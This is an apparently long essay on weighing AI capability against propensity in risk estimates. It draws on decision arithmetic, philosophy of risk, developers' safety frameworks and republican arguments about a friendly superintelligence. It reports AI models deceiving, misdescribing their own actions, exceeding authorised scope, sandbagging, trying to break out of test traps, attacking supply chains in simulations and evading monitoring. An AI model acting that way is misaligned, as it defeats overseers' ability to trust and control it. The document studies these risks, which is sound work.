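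Harm in situations that nobody foresaw is harder to estimate. The office might start keeping its only payroll records in the archive without changing the −5 that the program assigns to losing the archive. If a real fault then spreads, the program deletes the payroll records. Its beliefs are true and its preferences have not changed, but those preferences no longer match what the office cares about.

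Capability can also affect whether an agent acts. For example, an agent might value a successful theft at 10 and getting caught at −90. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth 10p − 90(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.9. At p = 0.8 it never tries to steal. If an upgrade raises p to 0.95, an attempt is worth 5, so it tries at the first opportunity. An observer who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent has these preferences should then raise her estimate of the probability of a successful theft from zero to 0.95 per cent. The agent's good behaviour before the upgrade gives her no reason to lower the 1 per cent, since an honest agent would have behaved the same way.

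Expected harm is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size. If the office gives its program access to ten archives instead of one, and any misuse would destroy them all, the expected loss is ten times as great even if the probability of misuse stays at 1.4 per cent.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe how AI could cause disaster separately from how likely it is, and decline to assign probabilities to existential outcomes. They also note that misuse, failures within an organisation and competitive pressure can involve different properties of a system. Their caution about probabilities is reasonable, because little is known about most of the factors. The sum is still useful without reliable figures, because it shows which estimates a conclusion depends on.

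### Harmful preferences without the means

The product is also zero when the last factor is zero. If the office program prefers the archive's loss to everything else but has no permission to delete files, it is no more likely to delete the archive than a program that prefers to keep it. One might conclude that harmful preferences are acceptable in a weak enough system.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, rejects this. He asks what would happen if an AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome by choosing it. If the result would be a catastrophe, he argues, the programmers have given the AI preferences that in some sense favor hurting them, and only its ignorance or weakness prevents the harm. He thinks they should treat this as a bug and write different code.

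The test is close to a mirror image of could-if-willing, since it keeps the agent's preferences the same and gives it unlimited powers.

Yudkowsky compares an AI that fails the test to a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. Even if the planets wouldn't line up for a hundred years, NASA's engineers would conclude that the rocket's program handles some general case wrongly, and fix it. He also argues that an advanced AI's safety shouldn't rest on programmers' guesses about the limits of its power or how quickly that power might grow, because they can't be very confident about either.

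Suppose programmers estimate that a hostile system has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping, but there is a 5 per cent chance that they have misjudged it and the real figure is one in two. The overall chance of escape is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 2.6 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

An AI can pass the test without knowing how to use unlimited power well. It could notice that it had gained an ability no programmer had approved, and pause until one did. It could also restrict itself to kinds of plans that its users have already allowed, so that new options wouldn't change what it does until they allowed more. The ordinary office program does badly on this test. With unlimited power, it would choose a world in which the report is filed and all the records are safe, but it would be indifferent to whether any of the staff were alive, because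 its utility function gives them no weight.

Yudkowsky accepts physical barriers as a second line of defence, after the AI's design. Programmers who have designed an AI that doesn't want unapproved contact with the outside world can still put its hardware in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. But he objects to building a system that searches for ways round its barriers, even if everyone expects the search to find nothing.

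A reader commenting on a copy of Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* on another website asks whether a system with many interacting parts must remain safe if one part becomes omniscient and the others don't. He thinks this would be nice to have but very ambitious, and he doesn't expect large differences in power to go unnoticed. Someone replies that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or shut down. Another commenter points out that the first reader had said the scenario was unlikely, not that it was safe.

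*Robustness to Scale*, a blog post on a related idea, recommends that an AI's safety not depend on its "not being too powerful". It accepts that developers may end up building a system that fails this standard, but says they should at least realise they are doing so. A commenter on the post is less concerned about differences in capability between parts of a system, because developers can often measure these.

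Measurement is a good answer for a program whose permissions somebody can list, but a weaker one for a system whose developers keep discovering new abilities after release. The omnipotence test is too strict as a condition for using a program, since hardly any software would pass. It makes more sense as a warning against treating the last factor as zero when it is only low or unmeasured.

### A capable model that does what it is told

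Researchers disagree about how worrying a dangerous ability is in a model that shows no inclination to use it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, discusses this question in relation to *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend. It compares research on scheming with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, which failed partly because trainers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see.

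Summerfield and colleagues suspect that some AI experiments have a similar fault. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers whenever a right answer might provide dangerous information, and it gave more wrong answers. This shows that the model can underperform on purpose, but because it was following an instruction, the result is weak evidence that it would do so unprompted. Such an experiment helps to estimate the chance of success but not the chance of an attempt.

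Summerfield and colleagues then consider the objection that a model capable of scheming poses a significant risk whether or not it has any propensity to scheme. They accept that capability creates a risk even without propensity, but they think this risk is "of a different order" because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do.

This is right about the danger from the model's own aims. If the model never pursues a goal that nobody gave it, that part of the expected harm is zero, and its developers can correct it just by telling it to stop. But the people who give it instructions include criminals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fully compliant model has a million users, that one in 100,000 asks for help with a serious crime, and that its help leads to success in one such case out of ten. Then ten people ask, and on average one crime succeeds. A model that refused nine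 of the ten requests would cut the average to 0.1. With a fully compliant model, the danger from misuse depends entirely on whose instructions it follows. The developer can tell it to refuse criminals, but that works only if it gives the developer's instructions priority.

The objectors might add that a larger version of a model that schemes only on request may scheme without being asked. Summerfield and colleagues rightly leave this possibility open. They answer that nobody knows how capability and propensity grow with a model's size, or whether they grow together, so researchers should test them separately.

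They also resist the suggestion that researchers should accept almost any data as evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. The expected-harm calculation supports them, because it multiplies the probability of a disaster by its size, and the size doesn't make the disaster more probable. Someone who raises her estimate of the probability because the stakes are high, and then multiplies by the stakes, counts them twice. She can still take precautions when the probability is low. Their paper is about how to gather evidence, and they say they don't consider scheming impossible or even unlikely in future models.

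### Is an improbable harm a small risk?

So far "risk" has meant the probability and size of a harm. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that probability is the wrong measure. On his *modal account*, the risk of an unwanted event depends on how little the actual world would have to change for it to happen.

Pritchard's *In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (2022) describes a lottery that everyone has to enter and whose winner dies horribly. Each person's chance of winning is tiny, but she would win if just a few coloured balls fell differently. Pritchard thinks everyone in this lottery is at high risk. He makes a similar point about a nuclear power station with one very reliable safety system. Without a backup, little might have to go wrong for a disaster to happen, even though one was improbable. A second safety system makes a disaster less likely and also means that more would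 have to go wrong to cause one.

This may explain why an unused capability seems threatening. If the office program has permission to delete files, an intruder needs to make only one change to get it to delete the archive. Without that permission, the intruder needs to make two. Even if we assume that both attacks are equally improbable, the one-change attack is a closer possibility, so on the modal account the program with permission carries the greater risk. A capable agent can still pose little risk. A surgeon could kill her patient with one movement of her hand, but the murder may be a very distant possibility because so much about her would have to be different for her to want to do it.

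Pritchard's best-known argument compares two hidden bombs. One explodes if six particular numbers come up in the next national lottery. The other explodes if the weakest horse wins a famous race by a huge distance, a very weak football team beats Manchester United by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a whole sentence in Polish during her next speech. He stipulates that the odds against each bomb exploding are fourteen million to one, yet considers the first far riskier. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, presented the two cases to 105 people. The participants tended to prefer the second bomb, but most judged the risks equal. Ebert and colleagues suspect that the second bomb is much less likely to explode than stipulated, which would explain the preference without a new theory of risk.

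The two accounts combine risks differently. Someone may reason that they are unlikely to be late for work because their car probably won't break down and there probably won't be a traffic jam. Ebert and colleagues show that this reasoning is always valid on the modal account, because the risk that either will happen equals the higher of the two risks. Small probabilities, by contrast, add up. If a system has 1,000 independent weaknesses, each with a one in 1,000 chance of leading to disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. On the modal account, the risk of at least one disaster is still low if each disaster is remote. This makes the modal account a seriously flawed guide for people who guard systems with many small weaknesses.

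Another difficulty is that no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. If there is asbestos in a wall, the modal risk of asbestos is as high as it can be, so a builder can correctly call the risk low only if there is none, and he doesn't know whether there is. Pritchard distinguishes the actual risk from the best assessment someone can make with limited information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that fits this distinction, a person who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain, but she is at no risk of poisoning, because they aren't. An observer who has doubts about an AI whose preferences are in fact benign may be in the same position, though she still has to act on her doubts.

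Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, accepts that everything true is at maximal modal risk. If nuclear waste lies under John's garden and is about to kill him, it would be odd to call the risk of its being there low, whatever John believes. Grossi thinks the probabilistic notion of risk is also legitimate.

*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* objects that the risk of an AI catastrophe would be low by definition on the modal account, because a technology that transformed the world would make it very unlike the present one. Pritchard could perhaps reply that only the changes needed to start the catastrophe should count, not those it causes. But the manuscript also has a stronger argument. If two dangers are equally probable, and one is slightly worse but much more distant, someone who ranked them by closeness could choose to prevent the milder one. Repeatedly choosing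 this way would, on average, make things worse.

The probability and size of a harm are therefore a better guide to how much protection is needed than how close a program is to causing it. Closeness can still help identify which probabilities need careful estimation. When a single edit would make a capable program cause a disaster, a small error in estimating the probability of that edit can greatly change the expected harm.

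### How other people respond

A capability can also cause harm without being used, because people respond to what they think a system might do. Suppose a clerk would lose 2 units of value by making a private copy of her files, and 100 by losing the files. The copy is worth making if she thinks the chance of losing them is above 2 per cent. If she learns that the office program has permission to delete the archive, and thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that it will, she makes the copy. Even if the program's preferences guarantee that it never deletes anything, she has still lost 2 units. The sum for the probability of harm leaves out this loss because it covers only harm from an attempt.

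The clerk acts on what she believes about the program's permissions, so a false rumour about them would have the same effect. Showing her the utility function might save her the trouble, if she trusts that nobody will change it. Thieves also have more reason to steal a system they believe is powerful, so the 2 per cent chance of capture may rise when a developer announces what its system can do. Such beliefs can also be useful, as when a guard dog that would never bite anyone deters burglars who don't know that.

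### Professor Procrastinate

The same questions arise about good acts. If an agent could do something helpful but won't, may a plan count on it?

Philosophers discuss this using the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986. In Jackson and Pargetter's version, the professor is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and is able to do it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review. If he declines, someone less qualified will review the book. Let accepting and writing be worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing 0.

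The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the two main views. *Possibilists* hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him over his life. *Actualists* hold that he ought to decline, because what would actually happen if he declined is better than what would happen if he accepted. Both sides can agree about what he is able to do, but they disagree about which of his abilities should count in determining what he ought to do.

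Smith distinguished two abilities that Procrastinate might have. He has the first if he can accept the review and write it, taking each step when its time comes. He has the second only if wanting *now* to write the review next month would result in his writing it then. Procrastinate has the first ability but may lack the second, because his good intentions will have faded by next month. Could-if-willing doesn't settle which ability matters, because it doesn't specify how long the changed preferences last. He writes the review if we put it at the top of his ranking for the whole month, but if we put it there only for today, he accepts and then doesn't write it.

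The main objection to possibilism is that someone who follows it may bring about the worst result. The professor does his supposed duty by accepting, and the outcome is worth 0. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline if he won't write. The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people too easily. The professor escapes a duty to accept only because he would later fail to do something fully within his power.

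This complaint has some force when we are judging the professor, but much less when an editor is deciding whom to invite. She controls the invitation and not his writing, so if she knows that he won't write the review, inviting him leads to 0. Many possibilists would agree with her. When critics point out that a friend ought to advise Procrastinate to decline, possibilists such as Fred Feldman answer that the friend, too, should do the best *she* can. Feldman compares this to the case of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to do so.

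Someone who plans to rely on an AI system is in the editor's position. Suppose a manager can give a program access to the archive, hoping it will make backups. Access with backups is worth 10 to her, no access is worth 5, and access without backups is worth 0. The program could make backups if willing, but they add nothing to its score, and filing another report always adds something, so it will file reports instead. If she grants access because it "could make backups", she gets 0. She would do better to change its utility function, if she can, so that backups count. Otherwise she should refuse access.

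She may not be certain what the program will do. If she thinks it will make backups with probability p, granting access has an expected value of 10p and refusing it is worth 5, so she should grant it only if p is above 0.5. At p = 0.3, for example, access is worth only 3. She weights the helpful act by the chance that the program will do it, just as an observer weights a harmful one. *Probabilism* proposes a third view in the moral debate, for people who think that free choice requires an open future, but the manager doesn't need a theory of freedom to use this rule.

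## How developers and regulators count capability and propensity

A company deciding whether to release a model seldom has a reliable figure for how often the model will do what it shouldn't. The companies and governments that wrote safety rules in 2025 and 2026 mostly start from what a model could do if willing. They then consider how it tends to behave, as one possible reason to think the danger is under control.

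### Thresholds for what a model could do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability would significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model with Critical capability would create a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

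None of the thresholds depends on what a model tends to do. In cybersecurity, for example, a model can reach the Critical level by being able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal, whether or not it would ever adopt such a goal unprompted.

OpenAI's testing follows the same logic. Testers want to know what a determined criminal could do with the model, so they use a version that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, training a separate variant if necessary, and give it the best scaffolds they have. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, they may also fine-tune the model, because outsiders could do that. Removing the refusals also gets rid of most of the non-attempts that Harding and Sharadin would otherwise have to discard. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better scaffold.

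OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that testers can measure the capabilities behind it. That condition would exclude many propensities. But OpenAI's framework defines two "research categories", areas that OpenAI is still studying, in terms of "ability and propensity". One is *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than under real conditions. The other is undermining the safeguards placed on the model. Both tendencies would make the rest of the framework unreliable, so OpenAI can't ignore them. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans either to find a test that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

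OpenAI says its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2025 versions of that policy also required stronger safeguards when a model crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and Semafor reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic still uses capability thresholds, and in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) it judged that the model had not crossed the one for novel chemical or biological weapons.

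### Good behaviour as a safeguard

OpenAI considers propensity when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It lists five kinds of claim that a safety report could make about the danger that a model might cause harm by itself. Some deny that the model could cause the harm if willing, and others deny that it could do so given its preferences.

| Claim in the safety report | Reading of "could" that it denies |
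|---|---|
| The model can't carry out such tasks on its own | If willing |
| It lacks the access or permissions it would need | If willing |
| People or other AI systems would detect and stop it | If willing |
| It applies human values even in unfamiliar situations | Given its preferences |
| It follows instructions, and these rule out the harm | Given its preferences |

The safeguards against malicious users also differ in kind. Training a model to refuse criminals' requests changes its propensities, while giving access only to trustworthy customers relies on those customers' preferences.

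A model's good behaviour can therefore help to justify releasing it, but neither good nor bad behaviour changes its capability level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, points out that of the three categories, only High capability in cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment, and probably only for large-scale internal use. OpenAI partly fills this gap elsewhere in the framework by calling for a report on misalignment when a model is High in any category and can also carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

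### The rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. It lists model propensities, alongside capabilities, as a source of risk that companies must consider. Companies must define risk tiers, the levels at which they have to act, in terms of capabilities, and may also include propensities.

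OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Code and a Californian law, shows how one company used that freedom. One of its categories is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Propensity ought to matter most here, because a model has to act to escape control. OpenAI's description of the danger includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. But the category's three tiers mostly describe abilities. A model at tier 1 may underperform slightly in tests "when instructed", and one at tier 2 can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". The second phrase is effectively could-if-willing. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and when it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation.

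Rules about incidents, by contrast, count what a system has done, so nobody has to estimate how likely it was to do it. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) report that California includes loss of control among the incidents that developers must identify and report. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would define loss of control to include an AI system operating beyond its intended scope or subverting a shutdown mechanism.

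### Leaving both questions open

*The Singapore Consensus* treats capability and propensity as separate research problems. For loss of control, it calls for research into whether a system could evade oversight or obtain money and computing power, and into how often and why it uses such abilities against its developers' wishes. The paper describes the science of measuring either one as "nascent". It notes that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results when researchers change simple features of the experiment. It also says scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. If so, a regulator would not know which preferences to hold fixed when assessing a model.

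Stix and colleagues respond by setting both factors aside and looking at the setting in which people use the system, the resources it can reach, and its permissions. They would ask whether the office program needs permission to delete files, and withdraw that permission if it doesn't. That protects the archive even from a faulty warning, which matters to them because they expect some malfunctions to continue even if someone solves the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has or could get everything it needs to escape control except a trigger, which could be bad preferences or a simple fault.

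This approach cannot avoid the question of capability entirely. Stix and colleagues warn that a very advanced system might manipulate its users into giving it more permissions, so whoever sets the permissions has to know how persuasive the system is. They also expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems wider access.

Some of the disagreement is about what "capability" means. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), by Khoo, Foo and Lee, presents a framework for organisations that use AI agents, and uses "capabilities" to mean the actions an agent can take with the tools and resources it has. The office program would therefore lose a capability if its permission were removed, whereas in OpenAI's usage a model that could write an attack still has that capability even if the company blocks its internet connection.

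### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI made two decisions in September 2026 that rested on different kinds of evidence. The first was to place GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, where it had placed no earlier model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed it on 1 September.

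The evidence was about what Astra could do "with the right tools and access". It got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known security flaws. Because it might have come across those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on that test than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then had Astra look for flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found unknown ones and ways to exploit them. OpenAI didn't claim that Astra would attack anyone unprompted, and didn't need to show that it would.

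OpenAI's 2025 framework had committed it to halting development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's training and release while it strengthened its protections, then judged them sufficient, partly because of how Astra behaved. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, while Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would try to break into the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried in 56 per cent of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and released it two days later.

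The second decision was to shelve the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the problem was not simply that the model was more powerful.

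Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays Reuters' account, adds that OpenAI gave no new release date.

The two decisions are consistent. OpenAI wants "a very high standard for alignment" in models with Astra's cyber capabilities. GPT-6 Astra's capabilities determined how well it had to behave, and OpenAI concluded that it behaved well enough. GPT-6.1 failed on behaviour, so more evidence about its skill would not have helped.

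### Results from the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute has published evidence of both capability and propensity. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts when testers instructed it to. In July 2026, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across 10 of 122 runs.

The figures 3 in 10 and 10 in 122 measure different things and should not be compared as measures of how dangerous a model is. In the April test, the model was told to carry out the attack, so the result shows how often it succeeds when directed to. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 60 per cent, but three complete attacks are enough to show that the model can do it. The July figure shows how often agents did something they had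 no permission to do, which happened in about 8 per cent of runs. Those 10 runs contained 19 such actions, but dividing 19 by 122 would give almost 16 per cent and overstate how many runs were affected.

Mythos Preview's three successes don't show how often it would attack a network unasked. We also can't infer from the 112 clean runs in July what those agents could have done on request.

A third result from the institute complicates OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, which behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's trap. Mint reports that in the institute's simulations Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain. "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests" (The Next Web, September 2026) gives the figures as 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol. Testers used a pre-release version of Astra and had switched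 off OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse.

Part of the explanation may be that the institute's figures count *completed* attacks, which depend on skill as well as inclination. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both models attempted an attack in 40 per cent of runs, and that Astra succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 16 per cent. The totals would almost exactly match the reported figures, even though the two models had the same propensity to try. The two experiments also put the models in different situations, and a model may stay within its limits in one and not in the other. Either way, anyone claiming that one model is better aligned than another needs to specify the range of situations.

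### Are capability thresholds the right trigger?

The conflicting results for Astra and Sol support the usual argument for capability thresholds, that propensities are harder to measure than capabilities. If OpenAI had set its thresholds by propensity, Astra's level would have depended on whose simulation OpenAI used. Experts can dispute capability tests too, but a successful exploit of an unknown flaw in a well-defended browser proves that the model can do it.

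Propensities can also change quickly. Less than a month after calling Astra its most aligned model, OpenAI shelved the next version for behaving worse. Capabilities usually grow from one version to the next, so a company can see a threshold coming and start work on safeguards before a model reaches it, as the framework provides for. A company can also publish a description of how it wants its models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, but that doesn't show how they behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 and said its current models did not yet fully reflect the revision.

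The third reason is that other people may misuse the model, and Astra's restraint in OpenAI's traps does not prevent that. Capability thresholds cover misuse by thieves and dishonest customers as well as harm from misaligned models.

Khoo and colleagues add two practical reasons. An organisation with hundreds of AI systems can't study each in depth, but it can list what each is able to do and focus on those that can do the most. Lay people also find it easier to think about risks that come from actions. These are good reasons to sort systems quickly by capability, but they don't show that systems with more capabilities are "inherently riskier", as Khoo and colleagues claim. Left to itself, a model that attempts some harm in one run in 1,000 and succeeds in 90% of attempts is less dangerous than one that attempts it in one run in ten and succeeds in 30% of attempts. If a criminal is directing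 both, the first is more dangerous because its attempts succeed more often.

That example shows that relying on capability alone treats models that behave very differently as alike, or even ranks them in the wrong order. Sol, which OpenAI had placed below the Critical level, fell into OpenAI's trap in more than half the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' cyber skills. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical, so a company that waited for that threshold before worrying about misaligned behaviour would have been too late.

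On balance, capability is the better trigger for scrutiny, because it limits the harm a model could do, and good behaviour in tests doesn't lower that limit. But the decision to release a model should also depend on how it behaves, and bad behaviour should trigger scrutiny at any capability level. The Preparedness Framework of 2025 is weakest on that last point.

OpenAI has since moved in this direction. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it said that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also extended its monitoring for unauthorised behaviour to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Capability therefore still determines which models OpenAI monitors,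 but the monitoring now starts long before release. It uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

Monitoring has its own delays. Mint reported that on 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system issued an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

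Eight days after that incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing *any* reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the work by stage: containing models during research, testing their alignment and closely monitoring their behaviour when staff use them, and protecting against misuse and misalignment once the public has access.

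## Whether unused power over people is itself a wrong

The reasons given so far for counting an unused capability depend on what might happen, such as a mistake or a theft. Now suppose a very powerful agent wishes everyone well, has preferences that never change, makes no mistakes, and cannot be stolen. The expected harm from its power is zero. One tradition in political philosophy holds that the agent may still wrong people, simply because they live under its power.

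### The slave of a kindly master

The tradition is called republicanism, after the Roman republic, and its best-known defender today is the philosopher Philip Pettit. His *Domination and Subordination* (2026) traces it to the Roman contrast between a slave, who depended on a master's will, and a free person, who could choose as she wished regardless of what others wanted.

Republican philosophers think a slave is plainly not free, even if his master is kind and nobody ever interferes with him, because he does as he likes only with his master's permission. They conclude that freedom must be something other than the absence of interference. Pettit calls the master's power over the slave *domination* and defines freedom as the absence of domination.

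Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, give a more exact definition. A person is free to choose whether to do something to the extent that nobody has an "uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in her choice. Interference includes removing or penalizing one of her options, deceiving her about it, and threatening her.

The definition includes the word "uncontrolled" because some powers to interfere leave people free. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet, and she promises to return it no sooner than 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she restricts his choice, but on his own terms, so she doesn't dominate him. She would dominate him if she kept the key for his own good and he had no say in it.

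Lovett and Pettit also discuss nineteenth-century marriage, when law and custom gave a husband wide powers over his wife. Some husbands were kind, and some had mixed feelings about the power. Their wives were better off than the wives of cruel men. But these husbands still dominated their wives, because a wife kept her liberties only as long as her husband stayed well disposed toward her.

### Varying what the master wants

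Lovett and Pettit require that a person's protection hold "across possible variations" in what the powerful party wants, so it isn't enough that he is unlikely to want to interfere. Republicans therefore use could-if-willing deliberately, asking what the powerful party's power would allow if his preferences were different. Moen (2023) makes the variation explicit by defining robustness over "socially possible worlds", each a particular combination of preferences.

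Simpson discusses a test that the philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested on the republicans' behalf. We suppose that the powerful party wills to interfere, keep everything else the same as far as possible, including what other people want, and check whether the interference happens. This matches the definition of could-if-willing.

The match also holds for knowledge. Pettit holds that someone who doesn't know he has the means to interfere lacks the power to do so, much like Maisy, who didn't know the combination of the safe.

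Critics sometimes say that republicans ignore probability. Lovett and Pettit reply that republicans want interference to be as improbable as possible in each scenario, however unlikely the scenario is. Suppose a kindly master has one chance in 1,000 of turning cruel this year, and nothing would stop him if he did. His slave then has a 0.1 per cent chance of suffering interference. Now suppose a shopkeeper's neighbour has a 50 per cent chance of wanting to rob her, but the police would stop him 998 times in 1,000. The chance that he robs her is 0.5 × 0.002, which is also 0.1 per cent. The overall risk is the same, but a republican says that the slave is unfree and the shopkeeper is free, because he considers only how likely interference would be if the other party wanted it.

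No protection is perfect, so republicans need to say how much is enough. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference arising from the other's power to interfere.

### The friendly superintelligence

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers ever took control, they might keep us as pets "if we're lucky". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster however kind our owners were.

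1. A superintelligence could interfere in people's lives if it wanted to, and they could not stop it.
2. An agent with that power dominates people, whatever it wants.
3. People whom another agent dominates are not free.
4. So even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree.
5. Freedom matters enough to give us a strong reason not to build one.

Sparrow takes premise 1 from writers who worry about AI and who expect a superintelligence to defeat any attempt to limit its power. He has no firm opinion on whether anyone will build such a machine. Premise 2 comes from the republican definition.

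Sparrow's argument passes the rewriting test because its conclusion follows when "could" means could-if-willing throughout. Unlike the argument that a superintelligence would be fatal because it could kill everyone, it needs no premise about the machine's motives. Critics therefore have to reject the republican account of freedom or deny that losing this kind of freedom is as bad as Sparrow claims.

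Sparrow answers two objections. The first is that a friendly AI would interfere only when this was in our interests. He replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The second is that the AI would ask us what we wanted and then do it. He replies that being consulted is not enough. Citizens must also be able to check their government's power, if necessary by overthrowing it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

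### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, tests the argument by applying it to God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne infers that God is also perfectly good, since he would know which action was best and no irrational influence would keep him from doing it. Such a God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could control or overthrow him. By Sparrow's reasoning, God's goodness would no more prevent domination than the dictator's benevolence does, so God would dominate us and we should want him not to exist.

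Some people will accept that conclusion, but Luck is writing for those who don't, including atheists who wish God existed. He finds that each of Sparrow's reasons applies to God as well as to AI. He also notes that Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described.

Luck gives up the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which a friendly AI that cannot act against people's interests helps them become rich and decadent, until they destroy or dominate all other sentient life to protect their luxury. In a second future, the AI can act against their interests, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second AI is the better one to have, even though it dominates humanity. He concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that the right kind of agent could never dominate us for the right reasons.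 For support, he cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children because removing it would deprive the children of adequate care and intimacy.

This reply accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and denies only that this must be bad overall. But Luck's second future is better because the AI *uses* its power. His example therefore gives us a reason to want an agent that will sometimes step in, but no reason to think that a power nobody will ever use is harmless to freedom. Luck also acknowledges that the comparison with parents has limits, because adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

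### An agent that could not want otherwise

Sparrow then considers a superintelligence that is guaranteed to start out wanting to serve humanity's interests and never to want to change its own motives. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks the machine would dominate us, since "if it wanted to 'eat' us, it could". He says we would remain free only if the machine were unable to act against our interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to.

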